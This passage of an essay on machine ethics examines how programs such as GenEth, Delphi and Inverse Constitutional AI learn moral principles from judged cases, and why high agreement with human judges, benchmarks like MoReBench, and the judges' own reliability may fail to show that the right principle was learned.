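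It also responded to differences that should not matter, or missed ones that should. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the system judged spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Visitors to the public website soon got racist and sexist verdicts too, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

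Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers on a difficulty that closely resembles the case of GenEth's speeding drivers. They write that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but Delphi struggles with such cases, and an emergency might excuse it. GenEth can distinguish its drivers because an ethicist added harm to persons as a feature. Delphi's developers have no such feature to inspect or add, so they can only supply more judged sentences and test whether the verdicts improve.

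### A sentence has already selected the facts

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that Delphi learns from the wrong input. Moral judgements concern situations, but Delphi gets snippets of text with little context, and nobody can say in advance which context a moral decision requires. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

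This seems to be their most important objection about features. Whoever wrote "killing a bear to save a child" had already decided that the child matters and that the bear's age, the weather and the owner of the land do not. Delphi learned how such details affect verdicts, but a person had to notice them and put them into the sentence. A nurse could describe the same conversation to a similar system as "overriding a patient's refusal" or as "helping a confused patient reconsider", and get two different answers. GenEth's ethicist makes choices like these too, but others can see her scores and dispute them, while the nurse's wording looks like a neutral report.

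The objection leaves open the possibility that a machine could select the facts itself. A system that had a recording of the whole conversation, or the patient's full notes, would depend much less on one person's summary. But training it would require judgements of whole conversations, and most sentences in the Norm Bank are far shorter.

Talat and colleagues also find that the training labels mix moral judgements with others. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is advice about health. It gave "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first concerns a medical risk and the second a religious rule. With GenEth, an ethicist would have to name the feature in each case and so would notice the difference. Delphi's developers defend the mixture by citing psychologists who think that no coherent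 line separates moral norms from social conventions. That may justify including table manners, but it hardly justifies including health advice about allergies.

Another objection concerns ambiguity. Talat and colleagues doubt that any neural network can handle phrases like "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which may mean that the victim had the cheeseburger or that it was the weapon. Language models have improved so much since 2022 that ambiguity is now a weak reason to expect failure.

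Talat and colleagues conclude that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy". A verdict on what someone did implies that people ought or ought not to do it, even if the developers meant only to predict what crowdworkers would say, and users cannot argue with Delphi as they could with a person. Talat and colleagues would prefer specific safety measures that, like seat belts, need no moral judgement from the machine. Such measures work well when people know beforehand what to prevent, but they help less with a reminder robot, which has to do something when a patient refuses his medicine.

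In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues still defend learning from examples. They argue that it leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles would, though they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible. But they no longer present it as enough. They tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people, such as poor people's right to own property. It failed in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. The researchers therefore selected questions that Delphi had answered wrongly on its public website and collected further judgements on them from crowdworkers. Training on these judgements reduced the failure rate to 0.7%.

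Their second repair is a hybrid system that brings back a list, in the form of ten hand-written rules such as "do not kill". The system breaks a described action into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts, and adds verdicts from the rules. It then looks for the overall judgement that violates the fewest logical constraints between these verdicts. This is meant to prevent mistakes about cases such as genocide that creates jobs. Critics can also read the rules and see which considerations the designers chose not to leave to the crowd's judgement.

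### Principles written by a language model

A language model can also write the list. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a language model judges texts by a written set of principles, its constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this and tries to derive the constitution from judgements. The data are pairs of texts with the better one labelled, and the aim is to find at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible.

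Their algorithm gives a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random. A language model then applies every remaining principle to the labelled pairs, and the algorithm counts how often each gives the right label, the wrong one or none. It discards principles that give more wrong labels than right ones and those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. The n principles with the largest surplus of right labels over wrong ones form the constitution.

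Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers that people had compared for general quality. The labels are preferences between texts rather than moral verdicts. With the original labels, a constitution made little difference, because the language model already agreed with people most of the time without one. So they reversed all the labels, extracted constitutions from half of the pairs, and used them to predict the labels of the other half. GPT-4o reproduced 61% of the held-out labels with a constitution and 34% without one. In a smaller version with 65 pairs for learning and 65 for testing, the figures were 66% and 27%.

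These gains are real but modest in absolute terms, since random guessing would score 50%. The model normally agrees with 34% of the reversed labels, so always choosing the answer it would normally reject would score about 66%, which is better than the constitution did. The extracted principles therefore missed much of a very simple pattern. Some of the shortfall must be noise, because the people who labelled the pairs did not always agree. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one might follow such principles better. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, while Claude models from Anthropic used one of them fairly successfully.

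Different runs can produce different principles. Findeis and colleagues repeated the smaller test six times with different random samples and report the average agreement and its spread, but two constitutions could reproduce equally many labels and still lead to different judgements of a new pair. They call a constitution a "lossy", non-unique compression of the judgements. Randomly keeping one principle from each group adds to the variation. This may not matter much for a summary of what people tend to prefer, but an ethicist who wanted to adopt a constitution as a principle for nurses would at least have to compare several runs and see where they differ.

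Two other details of the algorithm would cause problems with moral cases. If only one refusal in twenty involved a religious objection, the algorithm would discard a principle about religious objections because it applied to only 5% of the cases, even if it was decisive for those patients. And because the language model proposes principles from one comparison at a time, it cannot find an exception by comparing cases. It might propose "tell patients their diagnosis" from the case of a patient who should hear hers, and "withhold the diagnosis" from the case of one who has asked not to know. If the two kinds of patient were equally common, each principle would be right half the time, and the algorithm would discard both. The model might well propose the exception from a single case, using what it learned about patients from other texts, but the exception would then come from those texts and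 not from the ethicists' judgements.

The principles are also in ordinary language, so a model still has to determine which output is "more polite". Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for interpretation. With GenEth, the ethicist at least has to commit to scores for each case, whereas a constitution can look finished even though most of its meaning depends on the model that applies it.

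Language models could perhaps be more useful in combination with a program like GenEth. A model could list every difference between the two speeding drivers whose cases clash, from their destinations to the colour of their cars, and ILP could search for rules that use these differences. But a rule based on any of them, even the colour, would remove the contradiction, so the ethicist would have to judge further drivers who share some features with one and some with the other. If exactly one of 32 differences matters, five verdicts are enough to find it, because each can rule out half of those that remain. If two differences matter only in combination, as holists would expect, the same five verdicts may lead her to the wrong one. She can guard against this with a sixth case, in which the two drivers differ only in the feature she has found. If she judges them the same, she has to keep looking.

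## Whether agreement with the judges shows that the right principle was learned

The obvious way to check what a program has learned from its features, however it got them, is to compare its verdicts with those of competent judges. This test is limited, because a program can agree with the judges almost all the time and still follow a rule that none of them would accept. The Andersons tested GenEth this way, so their results, which look good at first, don't settle whether it learned the right principle.

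### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can think by seeing whether its answers pass for a person's. In the variant that Anderson and Anderson call the Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and a machine each choose the better action in the same dilemmas. The machine passes if a "significant number" of its choices match the ethicist's, but Anderson and Anderson don't specify how many.

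The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from GenEth's four domains, which range from medication reminders to assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and most did on the other 11. They disagreed most about refused treatments, but the Andersons think people are less likely to leave those decisions to a machine.

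One of the five, however, was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, so they agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. That is only slightly lower than the rate for all five, but leaving out the project's ethicist changes the majorities more. A majority of the five always agreed with GenEth, so no dilemma had more than two dissenters. The 17 dissenting answers were spread over 11 dilemmas, so six must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. In those six, the outside ethicists split two against two. About a fifth of the test dilemmas might therefore be the contested kind that the Andersons would not leave to a machine.

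The choice of questions matters more, because 17 of the 28 were training cases. GenEth's principle fits its training cases by construction, so these questions only test whether other ethicists share the verdicts it was learned from. That is worth knowing, because the method relies on consensus, but they don't test how the principle handles new cases. Only the other 11 questions do, and outsiders gave 44 answers to them. The overall result is compatible with anything from 61% to 100% agreement on those 44 answers.

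Eleven questions are also very few. If a principle gave the wrong answer in one situation out of ten, 11 randomly chosen questions would have a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of missing every such situation. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 29 questions.

In assisted driving, six of the eight questions were the training cases. The two new ones concerned a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit, and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with no mention of a vehicle behind him. The hay question is a good one because it changes a single fact in a training case. But neither new question helps us choose between the published principle and the two rivals that fit the six training cases equally well. All three leave the braking driver alone, and all three take control from the mild speeder if we score him like the driver on his way to the hospital but without the danger to the passenger. No question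 concerned the driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian, the case that exposes the gap in the published principle.

In a stronger test, someone who had not seen the principle would choose the cases, including some on which rival principles disagree, and only ethicists from outside the project would judge them. Someone else would also have to translate each description into scores, because the ethicists read sentences but GenEth takes numbers as input, and any mistake in the translation should count as an error in the system. The Andersons expect better results if they reword the questions to make the relevant features clearer. This would probably increase agreement, but partly by directing the ethicists to the features the program already uses.

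### A benefit with a known rule

Even this stronger test would only compare verdicts. To find out how much a high score can hide, researchers need a domain where they already know the correct rule. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, created one by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies if all six conditions hold:

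1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The applicant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

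The last condition is rather artificial, but it contains the kind of reversal holists care about, since a long distance counts against one visitor and in favour of another.

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks on 2,400 invented applicants, half of whom qualified. Each description contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. On new applicants from the same generator, the networks were right between 98.75% and 99.25% of the time.

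He then took applicants who met all the other conditions and varied only their age and sex. Two networks granted the benefit at almost any age, even to small children. The third took some account of age and sex, though very inaccurately, and had the lowest overall score. None of the networks had learned the condition about distance.

They could score so well because most unsuccessful applicants failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon had generated 200 applicants to fail each of the six conditions and filled in their other details at random. A network that has learned only four conditions correctly rejects the 800 applicants designed to fail one of those four. The other 400 were designed to fail one of the two conditions it hasn't learned, but each learned condition rules out about half of those remaining, so only about 25 are wrongly accepted. With 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, the network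 is about 99% accurate.

When Bench-Capon tested the networks on a set in which every unsuccessful applicant failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. He also trained three new networks on data of this kind. Two learned successfully and reached about 98% on the harder test. They still granted the benefit 15 years too early, but they got the five-year difference between men and women right. On the original test, these two scored about the same as the original networks, so that test could not show whether a network took age into account.

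Moral training cases may well have the same defect, because the clearest examples of wrongdoing are often wrong for several reasons, as the unethical answers were in Dyoub and colleagues' customer service data.

### Tests for a single condition

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with later methods, running each version 50 times. They also built a separate test for each of the two difficult conditions. In the test for age and sex, every applicant meets the other five conditions, while age and sex take all combinations of values (with ages in steps of five). The correct answer then depends only on age and sex, so a network can't get it right by using other information. The test for distance works the same way.

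| Training cases | Ordinary test | One failure only | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000 with one failure only | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The ranges cover three networks, and the last row covers one. A network that granted everybody the benefit would score 50% on the distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned nothing about distance. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases helped only moderately, while better-chosen cases solved most of the problem. The networks could therefore represent the reversal, but they could do well on ordinary cases without learning it. Delphi's high agreement with crowdworkers was also measured on an ordinary test, since the test judgements came from the same collection as the training ones.

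Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with a real rule, the Dutch law on when someone must repair damage he has caused. They represented cases with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these reached 98% to 99% accuracy on the general test. But the rule requires that the wrongful act be imputable to the person, and when it was not, the networks usually still found a duty to repair the damage. Steging and colleagues put the error rate for such cases at 87.5%, but their reported accuracy of 91% to 94% on the test for this condition suggests that it was roughly between a half and three quarters.

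These results come from small networks and clear-cut rules, so they don't show that a large language model makes the same mistakes. But if most cases are wrong on several grounds, any learner can miss some of those grounds without losing much accuracy.

### Does a readable rule solve the problem?

The Andersons might reply that this is a good argument for GenEth, whose principle anyone can read. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, gave the invented benefit to a program that learns readable rules. Bench-Capon was one of the colleagues, and he kept the six conditions secret from those who ran the program. It returned six rules, under which an applicant does not qualify if he or she

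- has more than £2,900 in capital;
- is 59 or younger;
- is absent from the country;
- is not the patient's spouse;
- missed the contributions for two particular years; or
- is over 89.

These rules were also 99% accurate, so making the rule readable had not made it correct. The first five are right or nearly right. The last is absurd, and any reader would object to it. The list also leaves out the condition about distance and nine of the ten pairs of missed contributions, which is much harder to notice. A reader who did not already know that distance mattered would probably find the list sensible.

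So a readable rule makes the problem visible, but readers can spot a condition that should not be there more easily than one that is missing. GenEth's driving principle is missing a condition, and "staying in lane is better" looks fine until the reader thinks of a pedestrian.

Možina and colleagues then let an expert explain some of the verdicts. The program picked the case it most often got wrong in internal trials, and the expert gave the reason for the correct verdict, for example that the hospital was too far away for visiting an in-patient. At least one learned rule then had to cover that case and include that reason. After seven such explanations, the rule about people over 89 was gone and there were two good rules about distance. Accuracy rose only from 99% to 99.8%, even though the rules were much better.

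Even then, no rule mentioned the applicant's sex. All the men between 60 and 65 in the training data failed some other condition as well as the age condition, so the program could classify them correctly without a rule about sex. A man of 62 who met the other conditions would wrongly receive the benefit.

Collecting reasons along with verdicts would suit ethics, since ethicists are used to giving reasons, and GenEth already has them name the relevant features. It would move some of the work of codification back to people, but they would only have to explain a few difficult cases, which seems much easier than writing out the whole rule.

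### Testing without the answer

Bench-Capon concluded that we can evaluate what a network has learned only if we have independent knowledge of the domain. Nobody has the complete rule for ethics, but testing for a single condition requires much less. To test whether a program takes account of misunderstandings, we need one patient whose refusal the nurse should clearly accept, and another who differs only in having confused two drugs. An ethicist can judge this pair without knowing how to weigh every other consideration. Guarini uses such contrast cases to reconsider verdicts, but here they serve as a test of the program.

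We can also vary something that should make no difference, such as the patient's name. If the verdict changes, the program has learned something wrong, whichever moral theory is correct.

Neither test can find a consideration that nobody has thought of. If no one asks about the patient's children, a program that ignores the risk of infecting them will pass. The tests are therefore good at finding faults but much worse at showing that there are none.

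### Marking the reasoning of language models

Language models can give reasons for their verdicts, so researchers have begun to grade the reasons too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study, tested three language-model set-ups on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Predicting a violation every time would have been right in 77% of the cases. Two of the set-ups had exactly that accuracy, and the third got one more case right. Yet the quality of their written reasoning differed markedly, so accuracy was almost useless for choosing between them.

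*MoReBench* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt to do this for moral reasoning, with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular person's interest or to avoid a particular harmful recommendation. The experts weighted each criterion by importance, and a second expert reviewed each list. Another language model then marks which criteria an answer meets.

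To check that the scores did not reward one conclusion over another, the research team had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the score seems to measure something other than the verdict. The models' results were disappointing, and neither their size nor their performance in mathematics and programming predicted how well they did.

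In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think this was partly due to the test. A good answer to a dilemma need not mention every relevant consideration, so they gave models the experts' task of listing what a good answer should cover. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also report that 44% of the human criteria broke *MoReBench*'s requirement of generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

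This is a fair criticism of the low scores, but the high scores do little to distinguish between models. A Llama model with only 8 billion weights captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers were far worse. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have learned most of the relevant considerations. If so, the test measures knowledge that nearly every model has, and shows little about how a model uses it. They accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different tasks.

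A model's stated reasons may also have nothing to do with its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that they nearly always used the language of the highest stages of moral development, whatever the dilemma. In some models, the justification did not match the chosen action. One study can't establish how common this is, but it shows why high scores for reasoning are not enough. The paper suggests using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding justification supports the wrong action.

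Zhu and Lazar are sceptical of the pessimists, but they cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This is the test with the patient's name on a larger scale. Researchers only have to compare the verdicts, so the test doesn't depend on whether a model's explanation is accurate.

Other researchers have looked inside the models, as Guarini looked inside his network. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which neurons were active while a small model answered 54 moral prompts, once each. An automatic tool had described in words what each neuron responds to. About 5% of the neurons it listed had descriptions related to ethics, and these ranked higher in trolley problems than in other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues call the study exploratory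 and draw no conclusion about what caused the verdicts. A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer, and neurons whose descriptions don't mention ethics can still contribute to a moral verdict. To find out which considerations a verdict depends on, researchers would have to change the neurons' activity and see whether the verdict changes.

### Can there be a moral benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring them. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* that nobody can build one that measures whether an AI system is ethical. They say one reason is that AI researchers misuse moral dilemmas. Philosophers invented trolley problems to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. Most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five,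 and philosophers compare the two cases to ask why. A benchmark that treats one answer as correct assumes that the question is settled.

LaCroix and Luccioni also object that such a benchmark assumes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts for the system to get right. Researchers usually assume this without argument. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather speak of values, because doing so naturally leads people to ask which values a system has and whose they are.

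This is a strong argument against certifying that a system has good character overall, but it is weaker against narrower tests. The Ethical Turing Test can be read as measuring agreement with five particular ethicists, which doesn't require objective moral facts. A test that varies an irrelevant detail requires only agreement that the detail is irrelevant, not an answer to the dilemma. If the experts behind *MoReBench* have missed a criterion, others can point it out, much as an ethicist can add a case to GenEth.

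## Whose judgements the machine should learn from, and how reliable they are

The ethicists in GenEth's test agreed with most of its verdicts, but their agreement matters only if ethicists judge such cases well. GenEth's training depends on the same assumption, because Anderson and Anderson rely on a consensus of ethicists and would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Relativists think that value judgements are correct only for a particular society or person. Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree in many cases about which features matter and what one ought to do.

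A relativist can attribute the ethicists' agreement to their similar education. Still, a hospital can act on widely shared verdicts without first settling whether they hold for everyone.

Keeping machines out of contested decisions is sensible but difficult. If a reminder robot does nothing when a patient refuses his medicine, the effect is the same as accepting the refusal. Someone therefore has to take over in time, or the hospital has to do without the robot. Someone also has to find out beforehand which decisions ethicists disagree about, and the answer depends on which ethicists they ask.

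### Competent judges and considered judgements

Rawls, whose procedure inspired the Andersons, specifies whose judgements count in his "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). A *competent judge* needs no more than average intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, but he must look for reasons on both sides, know his own prejudices, and be able to imagine what other people's interests mean to them. None of this requires a degree in philosophy. Rawls also refuses to define competence by the verdicts a judge gives, because a theorist could then pick judges who agree with the theory their judgements are supposed to test.

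Even a competent judge's verdict counts only if it is a *considered judgement*. The judge must not stand to gain or lose by the verdict, must have looked into the facts, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must have reached the same verdict on similar cases. The case must be a real conflict of interests rather than a hypothetical one, and the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a principle.

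The Andersons' ethicists meet some of these conditions better than others. They have nothing to gain from a patient's refusal, and the search for consensus is meant to ensure that others agree. But GenEth's six drivers are hypothetical. An ethicist who has taught Ross's duties for twenty years may also, consciously or not, apply them when she judges a case. The program would then recover the principle she started from, much as Guarini may have found his labeller's standards in his network. Someone who has never studied ethics is less likely to cause this problem.

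### When a principle corrects a judgement

Rawls wanted principles that fit considered judgements, but as early as 1951 he allowed a principle to override some of them if competent judges compared the two and became convinced that the judgements were mistaken. He later called the result of adjusting both principles and judgements *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose a doctor accepts every fully autonomous refusal except that of one young man, who reminds her of her son. When she compares this verdict with the principle behind her other verdicts, she may find that she cannot defend the exception, and drop it.

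In GenEth, the ethicist's verdicts mostly correct the principle, rather than the reverse. After the first four driving cases, the principle favoured leaving a driver alone when he was about to hit a person. The ethicist later entered that case with the verdict that the system should take control, and GenEth changed the principle. But if she had entered the opposite verdict by mistake, GenEth would have accepted it too, because some principle of the required form fits that verdict and the other five cases. The learning algorithm has to fit every case, so a wrong verdict influences the principle as much as a right one.

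The Andersons leave the ethicist room to change her mind. When two verdicts contradict each other, she has to add a feature or a finer scale only "if the original determinations are correct", so she could instead withdraw one of them. She can also withdraw a verdict whenever she reads the principle and dislikes what it implies. An ethicist can therefore reach reflective equilibrium with GenEth's help, but the program detects only contradictions, so it misses any mistaken verdict that is consistent with the others.

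The program could also leave out each verdict in turn, learn a principle from the rest, and report when that principle fails to predict the omitted verdict. With six cases this would raise many false alarms, since each case may contain something the others don't. With sixty cases, a verdict that was the only exception would be worth rechecking.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Comparing principles with judgements works less well if something irrelevant influences both. Experimental philosophers have found that the order in which laypeople read moral cases affects their verdicts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the usual reply, the "expertise defence", which holds that such results are no evidence about trained philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's,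 not just different.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. People were more likely to give the same judgement of diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it if they read about the pushing first. The order also influenced whether philosophers afterwards endorsed the principle of double effect, which treats the two cases differently. The evidence was less consistent for principles than for cases, because the philosophers' views shifted on some principles but not on others.

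Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The cases were famous, so the philosophers had a good chance of anticipating what came next. Half the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case.

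The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes, and there are two programmes to choose from. One saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. In earlier research, people tended to choose the safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

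Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' judgements, at least as much as they affected the comparison group's. The delay did not reduce these effects, and they were no smaller among people who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

Order effects matter for GenEth because an ethicist enters cases one at a time and watches the principle develop. An early case could influence both her later verdicts and her willingness to accept the resulting principle. But trolley problems are designed to provoke conflicting intuitions, and 15 seconds is not much time to think. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether ethicists would waver over a man who refuses an antibiotic for long-standing religious reasons. Order effects are also fairly easy to guard against. Several ethicists can judge the cases in different orders, and the program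 can learn only from the verdicts that don't change with the order.

### The same patients on different days

People also change their answers when nobody is manipulating them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of ten sessions over two weeks, and six comparisons appeared in every session. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the patients, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial comparisons. Five of the 52 never changed an answer.

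Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer over the answers that differed from their usual ones. They were least consistent when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict.

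They then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs. In the control, models of an imaginary judge who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only about 89%, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore have come from the learning method rather than the people.

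Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. One common type of model made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable.

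Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, a machine should learn from their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what they thought was important, it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

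A program that has to fit every verdict handles such changes badly. Suppose a judge gives her usual answer to hard cases 87% of the time. The chance that she gives it in all of ten cases is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. If five such judges have the same usual answer and waver independently, a majority of them will give it about 98% of the time. Consensus therefore works well against random wavering, but it doesn't correct for an influence that pushes all five the same way.

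It also has a drawback, because the verdicts that rarely change are mostly those on which everyone agrees, and these often fail to distinguish between rival principles. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, so transplant surgeons or ethicists might be more consistent on the hard cases.

### Good data and good training

Steady, unanimous judgements can still be wrong. Greene (2017) argues in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that people learn their moral intuitions, so these can go wrong in the same ways as any learned response. A learner needs good data, meaning cases that represent the situations it will later face, and good training, meaning feedback in line with the values we hold as the final judges.

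Greene's main example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If experimenters feed it until it is full and then return it to the lever, it may keep pressing, because pressing itself has acquired a positive value. Greene imagines a philosophical rat who explains that it presses from a sense of duty. He thinks our horror at pushing a man off a footbridge may be similar. Pushing people off bridges normally does nothing but harm, and the feeling persists in an artificial case where it would save five lives.

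He is more optimistic about people's judgements in everyday life within a group, where they get plenty of practice and useful feedback. He is pessimistic about questions that divide groups, such as abortion, because each group trains its members in its own view. On this account, the Andersons are right to avoid contested questions and start with areas like health care.

But robots are new, and a nurse's sense of when to try again with a patient comes from years of conversations between people. Being asked a third time by a machine may feel different, perhaps more insulting or perhaps less embarrassing. By Greene's standard, we should put little trust in the agreement the Andersons expect about how machines ought to treat us until the people who agree have some experience of living with machines.

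Greene proposes a "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, which also takes into account what scientists know about how intuitions arise and when they fail. He expects this to favour consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. The proposal is easier to accept than the prediction. We can tell that the rat is making a mistake because we know it no longer wants food. But we can't tell whether the horror at pushing is a similar mistake without settling the disputed question of whether pushing is wrong when it saves more lives.

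### Correcting for known mistakes

A less ambitious approach corrects only the errors that the judges would admit. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* starts with a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning, with a few minutes to choose who would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. A hospital committee has more time, but its values may differ from those of the public, who pay for public hospitals and so have some claim to a say in these decisions.

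The proposal is to ask both the public and medical staff which features should and should not matter, collect their verdicts on cases where the features conflict, and predict what they would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. Researchers can measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants more information and seeing whether their verdicts change. They can reduce bias by leaving race out of the descriptions and checking whether another feature, such as a postcode, still indicates race. The surgeon could then compare his decision at three in the morning with a prediction of what he would say in better conditions.

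This seems promising for bias, because nearly everyone in the team's surveys agreed that race should not affect who gets a kidney. Confusion is harder to correct. Suppose someone gives a patient's children a lot of weight when comparing patients on nine features, but hardly any when comparing them on three. The extra features may have confused her, or they may really change how much the children matter, as holists would expect. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* admits that these two explanations can be hard to tell apart, so whoever corrects the verdicts needs some view about how moral reasons work.

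### From what people judge to what is right

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson (2021) object that people's judgements, however carefully collected, do not establish what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) likewise argues that purely empirical methods cannot yield genuine ethical principles. The objection goes back to David Hume, who held that no set of facts entails a conclusion about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies it to current ways of training AI systems on human preferences. It argues that more data would not help, because the data record what people chose rather than what they ought to have chosen.

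Applied to the Andersons' method, the objection is that "the nurse should accept this refusal" does not follow from "ethicists judge that the nurse should accept this refusal" without a further premise. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers one such premise, that machines ought to have our values, but points out that people know they will see both good and bad behaviour in others. A machine that copied all of it would copy the bad as well.

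The Andersons can use the narrower premise that when ethicists agree after careful thought about a familiar kind of case, they are usually right. This is much more plausible. The evidence on order effects makes it doubtful for trolley problems, but gives little reason to doubt it in the case of the patient with the religious objection. The premise does not come from the training cases, so it is fair to ask somebody to defend it, though needing a defence does not make it false.

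The objection is also weaker against case judgements than against records of behaviour. A nurse's behaviour is a fact about her, and it may be wrong, but her judgement that she ought to accept a refusal is a claim about what is right. Anyone who accepts that claim, not just the fact that she makes it, has a moral premise to reason from. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* takes a similarly modest view of its idealised judges, whose verdicts would be evidence of what is right but would not make it right.

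Critics who would rather start from principles also need a reason to accept those principles. Greene observes that nobody has derived a substantive moral principle from self-evident premises in a way that is generally accepted, and that philosophers usually test principles by asking what they imply in particular cases. Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, illustrates this kind of test with a deliberately silly theory that people ought to do whatever keeps their trainers dry. The theory implies that a woman should let a child drown in a shallow pond if saving the child would get her trainers wet. We can reject it without having a better theory, because we are more certain that she should save the child than we are of any theory. If this is a legitimate way to argue, learning from cases has at least as good a starting point as moral philosophy.

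### Moral experts outside philosophy

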